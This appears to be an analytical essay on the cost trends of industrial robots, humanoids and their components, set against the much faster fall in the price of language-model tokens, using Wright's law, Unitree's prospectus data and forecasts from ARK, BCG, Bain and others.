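In *Measuring Robot Quality*, Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021) used two Japanese price series from 1990 to 2018 to estimate how fast robots improved. The Bank of Japan publishes a quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots. The Japan Robot Association records revenue and units sold for each combination of industry and use, which gives average prices with no quality adjustment. Fujiwara and colleagues divided an index of these average prices by the Bank's index to measure quality per robot. For example, if the average robot costs 2% more this year while an unchanged robot costs 1% less, the average robot must be about 3% better.

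A few very expensive robots distort the average, so Fujiwara and colleagues tried three approaches. The first used ordinary means, medians and averages that drop extreme values. The second used a regression to extract the price movement common to all kinds of robot, and the third derived a price index from a model in which firms minimise their costs. In all three, quality growth was about three percentage points a year lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and in most versions quality fell in the 2010s.

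Measured quality can fall without any particular robot getting worse, since buyers may have moved to smaller and simpler models. But when it falls, the average price drops relative to the price of an unchanged robot. Some of the recent decline in average prices may therefore come from customers buying cheaper, less capable robots. Before 2005, by contrast, average prices understated progress.

The slowdown is uncertain because the Bank of Japan does not explain in detail how it adjusts for quality changes in each product. If it overlooked more improvements in the 2010s than before, quality growth would appear to have slowed when it had not. Fujiwara and colleagues also caution that their measure misses new uses made possible by better software, which is the main way AI would improve robots.

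Price trends also differ between kinds of robot. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) used Japanese records from 1978 to 2017 and found that welding robots became steadily cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. The paper links the fall in welding robot prices to two advances around the early 1980s, numerical control and the replacement of hydraulic drives with electric motors. An industry can make each of these changes only once, so the price decline that followed may not be a good guide to the future.

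### ARK's forecast for 2025

The investment firm ARK Invest expected a much steeper decline. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, put the learning rate for industrial robots at about 50%. He predicted that a robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that annual sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. In its newsletter *ARK Disrupt Issue 169*, the firm suggested that its cost forecast might be too cautious, because researchers at Berkeley thought they could build a two-armed robot for $5,000.

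Interact Analysis expected shipments to grow by 5% in 2025 and revenue by 2.6%, which would put the average price at about $25,000. That is more than twice ARK's figure. ARK also forecast more than five times as many sales as there were actual installations.

Korus had dismissed BCG's forecast of roughly $24,000 as far too conservative, but it was nearly right. BCG's sales forecast was also much better. *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, a BCG article by Zinser, Rose and Sirkin, predicted more than 500,000 shipments in 2025, or more than 700,000 in a more aggressive scenario.

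ARK's price forecast could have failed because the learning rate was too high, because sales grew more slowly than expected, or both. Checking this requires an estimate of cumulative production. In a talk published by Interactive Brokers, a speaker put the number of industrial robots ever made at about 7 million, which can serve as the total at the end of 2024. The learning rate then follows in four steps:

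1. Shipments rose from about 380,000 in 2017 to about 540,000 in 2024. If they rose in a straight line, makers shipped about 2.9 million robots from 2019 to 2024, so cumulative production at the end of 2018 was about 4.1 million.
2. Going from 4.1 million to 7 million is log2(7/4.1), or 0.77 doublings.
3. Over the same period, Interact Analysis's average price fell to 25.6/31.1, or 82.3%, of its starting level.
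4. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 0.823^(1/0.77), or about 22%.

The total for 2018 is the least certain of these numbers, but no reasonable value would produce ARK's rate. The IFR counts a robot as in use for twelve years, and its count of robots in use in 2018 was a little under 2.5 million. Even if nobody had made a robot before those twelve years, the learning rate would be 16%. For the rate to be 50%, the world would have to have made more than 13 million robots by 2018.

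Adjusting for US consumer price inflation makes more difference, raising the learning rate to about 42%. That is probably too high, since well over half of new robots now go to China, where inflation has been much lower. Korus mentions no adjustment for inflation, so the unadjusted figure of 22% is the fairer test of the forecast.

The effects of the two errors can now be separated. The first version of the forecast, ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017), described the drop to $11,000 as roughly 65%, which implies a starting price of about $31,000. That is close to Interact Analysis's price for 2018. ARK's sales forecast implies that makers would ship about 12 million robots from 2019 to 2025, whereas they actually shipped about 3.5 million. Starting from $31,100 and 4.1 million robots in 2018, Wright's law gives these prices for 2025:

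| Learning rate | With ARK's sales forecast | With actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7,900 | $16,800 |
| 22% | $19,000 | $24,900 |

Correcting only the sales raises the predicted price from $7,900 to $16,800, and correcting only the learning rate raises it to $19,000. The two errors therefore mattered about equally. The price in the bottom right matches the outcome largely because the 22% comes from almost the same data.

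The errors were also connected, because ARK expected falling prices to make sales boom. Adachi and colleagues estimated that a 1% fall in price raised the use of robots in Japan by 1.54%. If sales responded in the same way, a 65% price cut would have increased sales about fivefold, to 1.9 million a year. So even if ARK had been right about prices, its sales forecast would probably have been much too high.

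The 50% rate may have been a statistical artefact, like the steep curve for neoprene. When cumulative production doubles slowly, any price fall caused by exchange rates, cheaper computers or a shift to smaller robots looks like a large effect of experience. In a later ARK price series, cited by EY, the price fell from $47,000 in 2011 to $23,000 in 2022. ARK still expected it to fall another 50% to 60% by 2025, roughly the same percentage in three years as in the previous eleven.

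At current volumes, even ARK's learning rate would not make robots cheap quickly. The 600,000 robots installed in 2025 added almost 9% to cumulative production, which doubles about every eight years at that pace. A learning rate of 22% would then make robots about 3% cheaper each year, and a learning rate of 50% would make them about 8% cheaper. If installations reach 806,000 a year in 2029, as the IFR expects, a 22% learning rate would make a robot only about 11% cheaper in 2029 than in 2025.

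### The cost of a working system

These prices cover only the robot itself. A working system also needs sensors, safety equipment, a tool such as a gripper or welding gun, and engineers to program the robot and fit it into the production line. Klump and colleagues report the IFR's estimate that the robot accounts for roughly a third of the cost of a complete system. Zinser and colleagues put the share at a quarter for spot welding in American car factories.

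Zinser and colleagues also show how the cost of a spot-welding system changed over time. The totals and engineering costs in the table below are their figures. The robot's cost is calculated from its one-quarter share and their statement that robot prices had fallen by about 40% in a decade. The last component is the remainder.

| Spot-welding system | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hardware and software | $55,000 | $33,000 |
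| Systems engineering | $81,000 | $46,000 |
| Other equipment, including safety | $46,000 | $54,000 |
| Total | $182,000 | $133,000 |

The total cost of a robot system fell by 3.4% a year before inflation. Engineering costs, which include installation and programming, fell by about 6% a year, slightly faster than the robot's price. Zinser and colleagues wrote that the cost of peripheral equipment was "plunging as well", but their numbers imply that it rose before inflation and was probably about flat after inflation. It could have fallen before inflation only if the robot made up less than about 16% of the total cost.

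If the robot accounts for a quarter of the system's cost and its price falls by 3% a year, the total cost falls by less than 1% a year. Even if the robot were free, the buyer would save only a quarter of the total cost.

There is much less evidence on integration costs after 2014. BCG expected the spot-welding system to cost $103,000 by 2025, a decline of 2.3% a year. The IFR says that easier programming and integration are reducing deployment costs, but it gives no figures, and it represents the companies that sell robots. Thunder Said Energy, a research consultancy, found an average deployment cost of $130,000 across its case studies. That is close to BCG's figure for 2014, but the case studies probably cover different kinds of work, so comparing the two figures reveals little about the trend.

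Choosing a robot that needs less safety equipment and specialist programming has been the clearest way to reduce these costs. Zinser and colleagues describe the UR5, a collaborative robot designed to work safely beside people. It cost $34,000, or about $50,000 on average with installation. Installation added relatively little because the robot needed no safety cage and workers without programming experience could set it up for new tasks. The robot made up about two thirds of the total, so a cheaper arm would cut the total cost by a much larger percentage than it would for a welding line.

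Robots can also be cheaper than people in one job and too expensive in another. Around 2015, Zinser and colleagues estimated that a spot-welding robot cost about $8 an hour to run, including installation spread over five years, while a human welder cost $25, so the cost lag for that task was already over. A system flexible enough to do many kinds of work cost about $28 an hour, more than the average worker it might replace.

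## How fast are sensors, actuators and humanoid robots becoming cheaper?

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage than industrial arms. The world made only about 16,000 of them in 2025, but output has been doubling about every six months, compared with every eight years for arms, according to Denain and Rivière in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Under Wright's law, humanoids should therefore be getting cheaper much faster than arms. But their parts have their own experience curves. Phone and car makers have bought some of these parts in huge numbers for years, while other parts have few buyers outside robotics and machine tools.

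The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the parts of a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Its *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* divides that cost roughly as follows, with the rest going to items such as wiring and cooling.

| Part | What it does | Share of parts cost | Existing mass market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Move the joints | 40–60% | For motors and their electronics, but not for roller screws or the most precise gears |
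| Sensing | Detects surroundings, balance, force and touch | 10–20% | For cameras, motion chips and lidar, but not for force and touch sensors |
| Computing | Runs the AI and coordinates the joints | 10–15% | Yes |
| Structure | Carries the load and protects the parts | 5–10% | For ordinary metal parts |
| Battery | Powers the robot | 5–10% | Yes |

Robot makers also pay for assembly. The Chinese company Unitree, which says it shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other maker, reports its production costs in its listing prospectus, 宇树科技's *招股说明书* (2026). Materials made up 82% of these costs in 2025, direct labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. Labour costs divided by the number of robots sold fell from about 3,900 yuan per robot in 2023 to about 1,900 yuan ($280) in 2025. These figures are rough because Unitree also sells components separately. Workers still do most of the assembly by hand,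 so the saving did not come from using robots to do it.

### Parts that other industries buy in bulk

Cameras let a robot locate objects, and motion-sensing chips measure how its body tilts and turns. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion sensing chips a year. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of those cameras. Building humanoids therefore adds almost nothing to cumulative output of these parts, and their prices will follow the phone and car markets. There seems to be no public price series for the versions that robots use, which can differ from the mass-market ones. McKinsey notes that many motion sensors are not stable enough for a machine balancing on two legs, and that vision hardware from driverless cars is often too bulky.

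Prices are better documented for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because one of its largest makers publishes both revenue and shipments. The Chinese company Hesai earned 3,028 million yuan in 2025 and shipped 1.62 million lidars, according to the results release reprinted by Quiver Quantitative (2026). That is about 1,870 yuan ($267) per lidar for the year, and the figure for the last quarter was 1,585 yuan. Hesai's finance chief said revenue rose 46% over the year while shipments tripled, so revenue per lidar roughly halved.

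Hesai's cumulative shipments doubled at most twice during 2025, even assuming it sold nothing before 2024, so the implied learning rate is at least 30%. That is well above the 22% estimated for industrial arms. Some of the fall in price reflects a change in what customers bought, because Hesai expanded that year into cars costing less than 100,000 yuan, whose makers presumably want simpler lidars. Demand also came mainly from cars. Sales for robots are growing and benefit from the lower price, but they contributed little to it.

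Robot makers can directly use battery technology from electric cars, according to the consulting firm Roland Berger in *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026). There is no separate price record for robot batteries here either. As a loose guide, the consulting firm Bain estimates that the parts cost of electric and hybrid cars fell 50–60% in a decade, or 7–9% a year, as Qian reports in *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (2025). Cheaper batteries may not make robots much cheaper, because makers may spend the savings on more capacity. Current humanoids run for two to eight hours per charge, and the industry is aiming for sixteen by 2028.

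The same could happen with computing. Most makers buy standard modules, such as Nvidia's Jetson series. If the cost of a given amount of onboard computing fell by 23% a year, the rate estimated earlier for AI chips in general, the total parts cost would fall by 2% to 3.5% in the first year. But Roland Berger expects capable humanoids to need more than 200 trillion operations per second on board, and a maker that keeps upgrading its chips will not get that saving.

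### Parts with few other buyers

An actuator combines parts from both groups. Its motor and power electronics resemble those in electric cars. Its reducer, the gearbox that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation to slow, strong rotation, is harder to make cheaply. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. A small group of companies, including Harmonic Drive of Japan and Leaderdrive of China, makes the compact strain-wave type. McKinsey considers its production hard to scale up because it needs special tooling, precise measurement and long testing.

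None of these sources gives a price series for reducers. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers are accepting lower margins and investing aggressively, much as Chinese firms did in solar panels. This suggests that prices are falling, but doesn't show how fast. Humanoids still account for little of the demand. By Denain and Rivière's figures, 16,000 humanoids would use only 2% to 4% of the roughly 17 million reducers of the three main types made worldwide each year. Humanoid production would probably have to reach hundreds of thousands a year before it moved reducers far along their experience curve.

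Some designs also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line, for example to bend a knee. Six-axis force sensors, often in the wrist or ankle, measure pushes and twists in every direction. Both parts have few suppliers, and makers have automated little of the sensors' production and calibration. Bain estimates that the two parts make up about 40% of a humanoid's production cost and will become 70–80% cheaper as more companies make them. That share is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's breakdown unless the robot has many screws, because 40% would be most of the cost McKinsey attributes to actuators and sensing.

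Bain expects the cost of a humanoid to fall 60–70% by 2035. If parts that make up 40% of the cost become 75% cheaper, the total falls by only 30%. To meet Bain's forecast, everything else, including parts that already have a mass market, would have to become 50–67% cheaper too.

Roland Berger says that actuator costs are "declining drastically (up to 50 %)" but gives no period, so the figure cannot be converted to an annual rate. It also says that commercial use requires a cut of 50–90%, which does not show how fast costs are falling.

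Hands may be the hardest part to make cheap. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. Unitree's most elaborate hand has 20 movable joints and 94 touch sensors, close to the 100 or more that Roland Berger thinks a hand needs for a human-like sense of touch. Advanced hands also last less than a year in heavy use, so replacing them is a running cost. Roland Berger forecasts that in 2035 the hands of an advanced humanoid will cost about $1,400 and all its parts $11,000. If hands still lasted only a year, a robot used for five years would need four replacement sets for $5,600, adding about half to the original cost of its parts.

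As some of a robot's parts quickly get cheaper, the rate at which its total cost falls depends more on the parts whose prices fall slowly. Suppose half of a robot's cost falls by 20% a year and the other half stays the same. The total falls by 10% in the first year but by only about 5% in the sixth, because by then the parts that did not get cheaper make up three quarters of the cost.

### Unitree's prices and costs

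The best public record for whole robots also comes from Unitree, which makes humanoids and four-legged robots. The table gives averages per robot sold, in yuan. The prices and sales for 2023 to 2025 come from Unitree's prospectus, and the costs for those years are its production costs divided by the number of robots sold. For 2022, the price and sales come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and the cost comes from Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

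| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | none | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average cost | | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Four-legged robots sold | 2,403 | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price | 38,600 | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost | 22,300 | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 72% in two years, but the 2023 average covers only five robots. Unitree says these are not comparable with later ones, because humanoids were scarce then and it could charge about eight times what they cost to make. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) cites what is almost certainly this series, a fall from about $85,000 to $25,000 at "one leading manufacturer", as evidence of a steep experience curve. It was published by RethinkX, a research group that argues robots will soon make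 labour almost free.

From 2024 to 2025, the average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 36% and their unit cost by 23%. If Unitree had kept its 2024 margin, the average price in 2025 would have been about 199,000 yuan, so a substantial part of the price drop came from a lower margin. Unitree says it cut prices because competition was growing. Unit cost fell partly because Unitree sold smaller robots. The G1, which went on sale in 2024, is 132 cm tall and weighs 35 kg, while the earlier H1 is about 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. The cost of an unchanged robot therefore probably fell by less than 23%.

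The average cost of Unitree's four-legged robots fell by 16% a year from 2022 to 2025, but their average price fell by only 8% a year, so the company's margin on them widened. A forecaster who used prices as a stand-in for costs would have understated progress in four-legged robots and overstated it in humanoids. The close link between costs and prices that Dosi and colleagues found in established manufacturing does not hold for Unitree.

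Unitree says the market prices of its main materials were broadly stable over these years. It credits its savings to better production methods, larger orders and making its own motors, reducers and other key parts. This suggests that much of the fall in costs came from Unitree's own engineering, and that a rival buying the same parts from suppliers would have saved less.

The costs also imply a rough learning rate. Unitree's cumulative sales of four-legged robots rose from at least 2,403 at the end of 2022 to about 35,700 three years later, or at most 3.9 doublings. Over that time the average cost fell by 41%, which implies a learning rate of at least 13%. Counting robots sold before 2022 would raise this rate somewhat. For humanoids, cumulative sales doubled 3.8 times in 2025 alone, and the 23% fall in cost implies a learning rate of only about 7%. That probably understates what the company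 learned, because its humanoids share many parts with the four-legged robots it had already been making for years.

On these figures, legged robots got cheaper quickly because their cumulative output doubled quickly, not because their costs fell more with each doubling than those of industrial arms. At a learning rate of 13%, costs fall by 24% a year if cumulative output doubles every six months, but by 7% a year if it doubles every two years. Growth may already be slowing. Unitree's revenue rose 69% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 333% a year earlier, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

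### The Goldman Sachs estimate and other forecasts

The most quoted figure for humanoids is Goldman Sachs's estimate that their manufacturing cost fell by about 40% in one year. Its analysts had expected 15–20% a year. RethinkX dates the fall to 2025, but Goldman appears to have published the estimate in early 2024. If so, hardly anyone was selling humanoids at the time, and the estimate must rest mainly on analysts' guesses at the cost of a few early machines. Unitree's own cost per humanoid rose by 9% in 2024, though from a base of only five robots. Goldman's estimate is at best one observation from an unusual year, so it is weak evidence of the rate to expect over a decade.

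Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money, and consultants sell advice to firms considering entering the market, so both gain from excitement about humanoids. Even so, they forecast much slower price declines than Goldman's figure. Bain forecasts a 60–70% fall over ten years, or 9–11% a year.

Unitree's costs and prices are already below some of these forecasts. Bain expects the parts of a humanoid to cost $10,000 to $20,000 in 2035, and McKinsey describes less than $20,000 as a common long-term target. According to its accounts, Unitree's average humanoid cost about $9,000 to make in 2025, including labour. Roland Berger expects a small entry-level humanoid, 120 to 140 cm tall, to sell for $8,000 to $10,000 in 2035, but Unitree already lists its 123 cm R1 Air at 29,900 yuan, or about $4,400. The consultants are probably picturing stronger machines that can work a factory shift.

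The market research firm GGII, which Unitree cites, expects sales of about 606,000 humanoids worth $15 billion in 2030. That is an average of nearly $25,000 each, almost the same as Unitree's average price in 2025. The average could stay near that level if buyers move from small research robots to larger working ones.

### What a list price buys

In mid-2026 Unitree's G1 started at 85,000 yuan in China, about $12,500, and RethinkX put its price at around $16,000. 1X's home robot NEO cost $20,000, or $499 a month. Tesla was aiming to sell Optimus for $20,000 to $30,000, but it was not yet on sale and cost considerably more to build.

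Businesses often cannot use the cheapest version of a robot. The basic G1 and R1 can walk, run, dance and respond to standard commands, but owners need a costlier version to install their own software. Unitree's customers paid an average of 166,400 yuan per humanoid in 2025, about twice the G1's starting price. Larger models account for some of the difference, but most buyers clearly did not pay the starting price.

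Price comparisons between companies raise the same problem. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. The low price is a real manufacturing achievement, but the comparison is between a light consumer product and a machine for industrial inspection. These two kinds of robot can differ widely even within one company's range. Unitree's consumer model, the Go2, weighs about 15 kg and can carry at most 12 kg, while its industrial B2 weighs 60 kg, walks with a load of more than 40 kg and resists water and dust. The average price of a Unitree four-legged robot is about $4,500, nearly three times the entry-level figure.

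Denain and Rivière find that most humanoids go to research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. A university laboratory wants a robot it can program and repair, and may not mind if it runs for only an hour or two a day. A warehouse would care far more about breakdowns and battery life. The prices that laboratories pay are therefore a poor guide to what a robot that works dependably would cost.

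Losses at robot companies are another reason for caution, although they don't necessarily mean that robots sell for less than they cost to make. Unitree's Chinese rival UBTech had a loss equal to 36% of its revenue in 2025, and Leju had one equal to 30%, excluding one-off items. Yet both had gross margins of around 40% across their products, so their sales covered production costs but not all of their spending on research, sales staff and administration. They could sustain their prices if sales grew enough to spread those expenses over more products. Unitree, with a gross margin of 63% on humanoids, could cut its average price by more than half before selling below production cost. Further price cuts are therefore likely even if manufacturing stops improving.

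### Does any series hold performance fixed?

A robot equivalent of the language-model studies would track, year by year, the price of the cheapest robot that could do a particular job to a fixed standard, such as unloading 300 boxes an hour for a full shift while dropping no more than one in a thousand. No one appears to have published such a series for humanoids. A researcher could adjust humanoid prices for strength and battery life, as the International Federation of Robotics did for industrial arms, but those measurements would miss most of what determines whether a robot can do a job.

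Software improvements make it harder to measure how fast robots are becoming cheaper. Unitree's H1 ran at 3.3 metres per second in 2024 and at more than 5 in 2025, and the company has repeatedly improved the G1's movements with new control software. A robot bought two years ago may therefore do more today than when it was new. A price index would miss this improvement, as it would with industrial arms.

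Two generations of Unitree's consumer robot dog offer the closest thing to a matched comparison. The Go1 cost 16,000 yuan in 2021, and the slightly larger Go2, which added voice control, cost 9,997 yuan in 2023. The Go2 was at least as good by its main published features, so the price of a comparable robot fell 38% in two years, or 21% a year. But the starting price was still just under 10,000 yuan in 2026, so the fall over five years averages 9% a year, close to the quality-adjusted rate for industrial arms in the 1990s. Two models from one company are weak evidence, and the Go2 may have improved after 2023 without a change in price.

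How long a robot lasts and how many hours a day it works can matter as much as its purchase price. RethinkX calculates that a $10,000 robot working 22 hours a day for five years would supply labour for about 25 cents an hour, before electricity and maintenance. If it worked eight hours a day and lasted two years, its labour would cost $1.71 an hour, nearly seven times as much. Today's robots are probably closer to the second case, because their hands wear out within a year and their batteries last two to eight hours.

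A more basic difficulty is that, for most physical jobs, no humanoid yet meets the required standard at any price. The capability date is still ahead, so there is no price for a fixed level of capability to track. The price falls so far could shorten or remove the eventual cost lag if the first capable humanoid is one of today's cheap bodies with better software. If it instead needs stronger actuators and hands that last for years, its price will start well above today's list prices.

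## Why does AI capability get cheaper so much faster than machines?

Under Wright's law, the annual decline in a price depends on the learning rate and on how often cumulative production doubles. If the learning rate is L and cumulative production doubles n times a year, each year multiplies the price by

(1 − L)^n

For example, if robot arms have a 20% learning rate and their cumulative production doubles once in seven years, they get about 3% cheaper each year. The formula can also be used to calculate the learning rate from a fall in price. If cumulative tokens served grow 10x in a year, they double about 3.3 times. If the price of a fixed level of capability falls to a fifth over the same year, the implied learning rate is 1 − (1/5)^(1/3.3), or about 38%.

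### How fast token volumes are growing

Google has published one of the longest series of monthly token totals. In *I/O 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total at 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew about 49x in the first year and about 6.7x in the second.

These totals include the AI summaries in Google Search, which nobody buys by the token. Traffic through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, is a better match for the token prices in earlier sections. That traffic rose 4.6x, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to figures collected by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

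China's daily total rose from roughly 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts worldwide growth at around 10x a year. The table also includes the world's AI computing capacity, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as another measure of output. The last column again assumes that prices fall 4x a year.

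| Measure of output | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, China | about 27x | 4.8 | 25% |
| Tokens, all providers | about 10x | 3.3 | 34% |
| Tokens, all Google products | 6.7x | 2.7 | 40% |
| Tokens, Google's API | 4.6x | 2.2 | 47% |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6x | 1.4 | 63% |

The same fall in price therefore implies a learning rate from 25% to 63%, depending on what one counts. The table also uses growth in yearly output in place of growth in cumulative output, which is correct only when growth is steady. Google's growth slowed sharply, so its cumulative output grew faster than its monthly output. Interpolating between Pichai's three figures suggests that cumulative output rose about 13x, or 3.7 doublings, in the year to May 2026. This lowers the implied learning rate from 40% to 32%.

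### Which factor explains the gap?

Industrial arms get cheaper more slowly than AI mainly because their output grows slowly. Their cumulative production doubles about every eight years, and their learning rate is about 22%. If arms kept that learning rate but doubled 2.2 times a year, like Google's API traffic, they would get 42% cheaper every year. If they kept their slow growth but had the 47% learning rate from the API row, they would get less than 8% cheaper a year. The other rows of the table lead to the same conclusion.

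Production of humanoid robots doubles about twice a year, nearly as often as Google's API traffic, but Unitree's figures imply learning rates of only about 7% for humanoids and at least 13% for four-legged robots. Even at a 13% learning rate, a robot gets 24% cheaper a year, while a 4x fall makes a language-model ability 75% cheaper, so more production alone would not close the gap.

### Does serving more tokens make them cheaper?

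This split is only bookkeeping. It rewrites a price decline as two factors, and doesn't show that serving tokens made them cheaper.

Language-model prices fall largely because of research and better chips. In the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms were the largest factor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) lists some of the techniques:

- Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.
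- Overtraining gives a small model far more training data than would be efficient if only the training bill mattered, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.
- Speculative sampling has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a system's total output by 1.6x to 2x.

A laboratory could discover any of these while serving few customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the algorithmic part of the price decline, about 3x a year, is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many tokens customers later buy, so research is more likely than sales volume to be the common cause. This evidence is indirect, and the match is loose because some other measures of efficiency in the same paper are much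 higher.

Serving many people does save money directly in one way. To produce each token, a chip loads the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory, and the same load can serve everyone using the chip at that moment. Epoch AI modelled this for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. With requests of 8,000 tokens, output rose with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870. Beyond that, output was limited by how fast the chips could do arithmetic, and extra users brought no further saving. A large provider can fill many such racks, so it would save little more this way by growing.

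The indirect effects of volume may be larger. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument that experience is associated with lower costs because it raises expected sales, which makes research worth paying for. This seems to fit AI companies well. Usage can also help a developer improve its models. Pichai, for example, credits heavy use of AI coding tools inside Google with helping to improve Gemini 3.5.

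But falling prices also increase volume, as they do for other products, and token counts can rise even when no more work gets done. Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, according to a measurement cited in The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*.

Higher volume by itself does not always push average prices down. In China, daily token use nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, while the average price of Chinese model services rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Both figures come from a research institute's report, as summarised in 金融界's AI-generated brief *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). The average probably includes newer and better models, so the price of a fixed level of capability may still have fallen.

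### Parts that depend on each other

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation for why some technologies have lower learning rates than others. Their model treats a product as a set of components, each with its own cost, and improves it by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw a new random cost for it and for every component that depends on it.
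3. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

After many attempts, the cost of the whole product follows a power law:

C ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, d is the number of components each change affects (including the one picked), and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, the formula becomes Wright's law with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−1/(γd)).

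| γd | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

Connections between parts slow progress because parts that are redesigned together must cost less in total than the ones they replace. Suppose γ is 1, a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $100, and today's parts cost $10 each. A new version of an isolated part is cheaper one time in ten. If the change also forces a redesign of two other parts, the three new parts together cost less than the current $30 only about one time in 220.

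The long-run rate of improvement doesn't depend on the number of components. A machine with thousands of parts could improve as quickly as a simple one if its parts did not affect each other.

When some parts have more connections than others, McNerney and colleagues replace d with

d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j)

where j runs over the components whose changes affect part i. Each part improves mainly through the least connected change that reaches it, and the part for which even that change has many connections sets the pace for the whole. It gradually comes to dominate the total cost. In simulations with one such part, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

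A humanoid has many connections of this kind. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, so its legs need stronger motors, which draw more power and produce more heat. A language model's parts are just as interconnected, but the systems around it seldom have to change when the model does. A new model still takes in text, returns text and runs on the same chips, so a developer can replace the old one without customers having to redesign much.

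The model is simplified: designers in it try changes at random, while real engineers use what they know. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, which matters a great deal for AI. McNerney and colleagues also say that γ is hard to measure separately, and they propose a test against real designs but do not carry it out. The appearance of 13% and 7% in both the table and Unitree's figures therefore does not confirm the model.

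### Slow design cycles

In the model, cost falls as the number of attempts grows, and cumulative production is only a proxy for that number. Software developers can make many more attempts per year than robot makers. Chinese industry representatives say the time between AI model updates has shortened from about three months to four to six weeks, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). By contrast, Unitree took about two years to replace its Go1 robot dog with the Go2.

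A change to a machine may need new tooling, parts from a supplier and a production run before anyone knows what it costs. Testing for wear adds further delay. Engineers can speed up some durability tests, but to find out whether a robot hand lasts three years in a warehouse, they may have to use it there for three years. A developer can test a new language model on thousands of questions in a day, although those tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

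### Adapting machines to each site

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) add a second cause of low learning rates. They reviewed published rates for low-carbon technologies and argue that the differences are explained by how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each user or place. Solar panels and LEDs are on track to meet climate targets, while nuclear power and carbon capture are not. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, engineers struggle to simulate complex technologies or test them in a laboratory, so they refine the designs slowly.

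Most of the cost of a typical robot system lies outside the arm, which is a fairly standard product, and much of that cost goes to fitting the system to one factory. Engineers carry some lessons from one factory to the next, but a welding solution for one car body may be useless for another. The world total of robots therefore overstates the experience that lowers the cost of a given kind of installation.

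Malhotra and Schmidt also warn that a complex technology that needs customising may have a much lower worldwide learning rate than its spread through local niche markets suggests. Their evidence comes from energy, but the warning seems relevant to humanoids, which customers so far buy mostly for laboratory use and publicity. Companies also have to adapt language models to their own work, which delays deployment and adds to its cost but has little effect on the price of tokens.

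### Materials, labour and wear

A machine also contains commodities, such as raw materials, whose prices don't follow an experience curve. For this reason, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) applies experience curves only to technologies. As manufacturing improves, raw materials make up a growing share of the machine's remaining cost.

That limit is still far away for small humanoids. Unitree's G1 weighs 35 kg. If its raw materials cost $10 a kilogram, they would come to $350, about 4% of the $9,000 that Unitree spent to make its average humanoid in 2025. Most of the cost comes from turning materials into precise parts, a process that manufacturers can still make cheaper. Wages are a more immediate obstacle in installation and repair, where skilled people do much of the work on site.

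Another reason is that a robot's parts wear out with use, while a model's weights do not. The chips that run the model do age, but thousands of users share them and technicians maintain them in one place, whereas robots need maintenance wherever they are used.

### Software improvements reach every user at once

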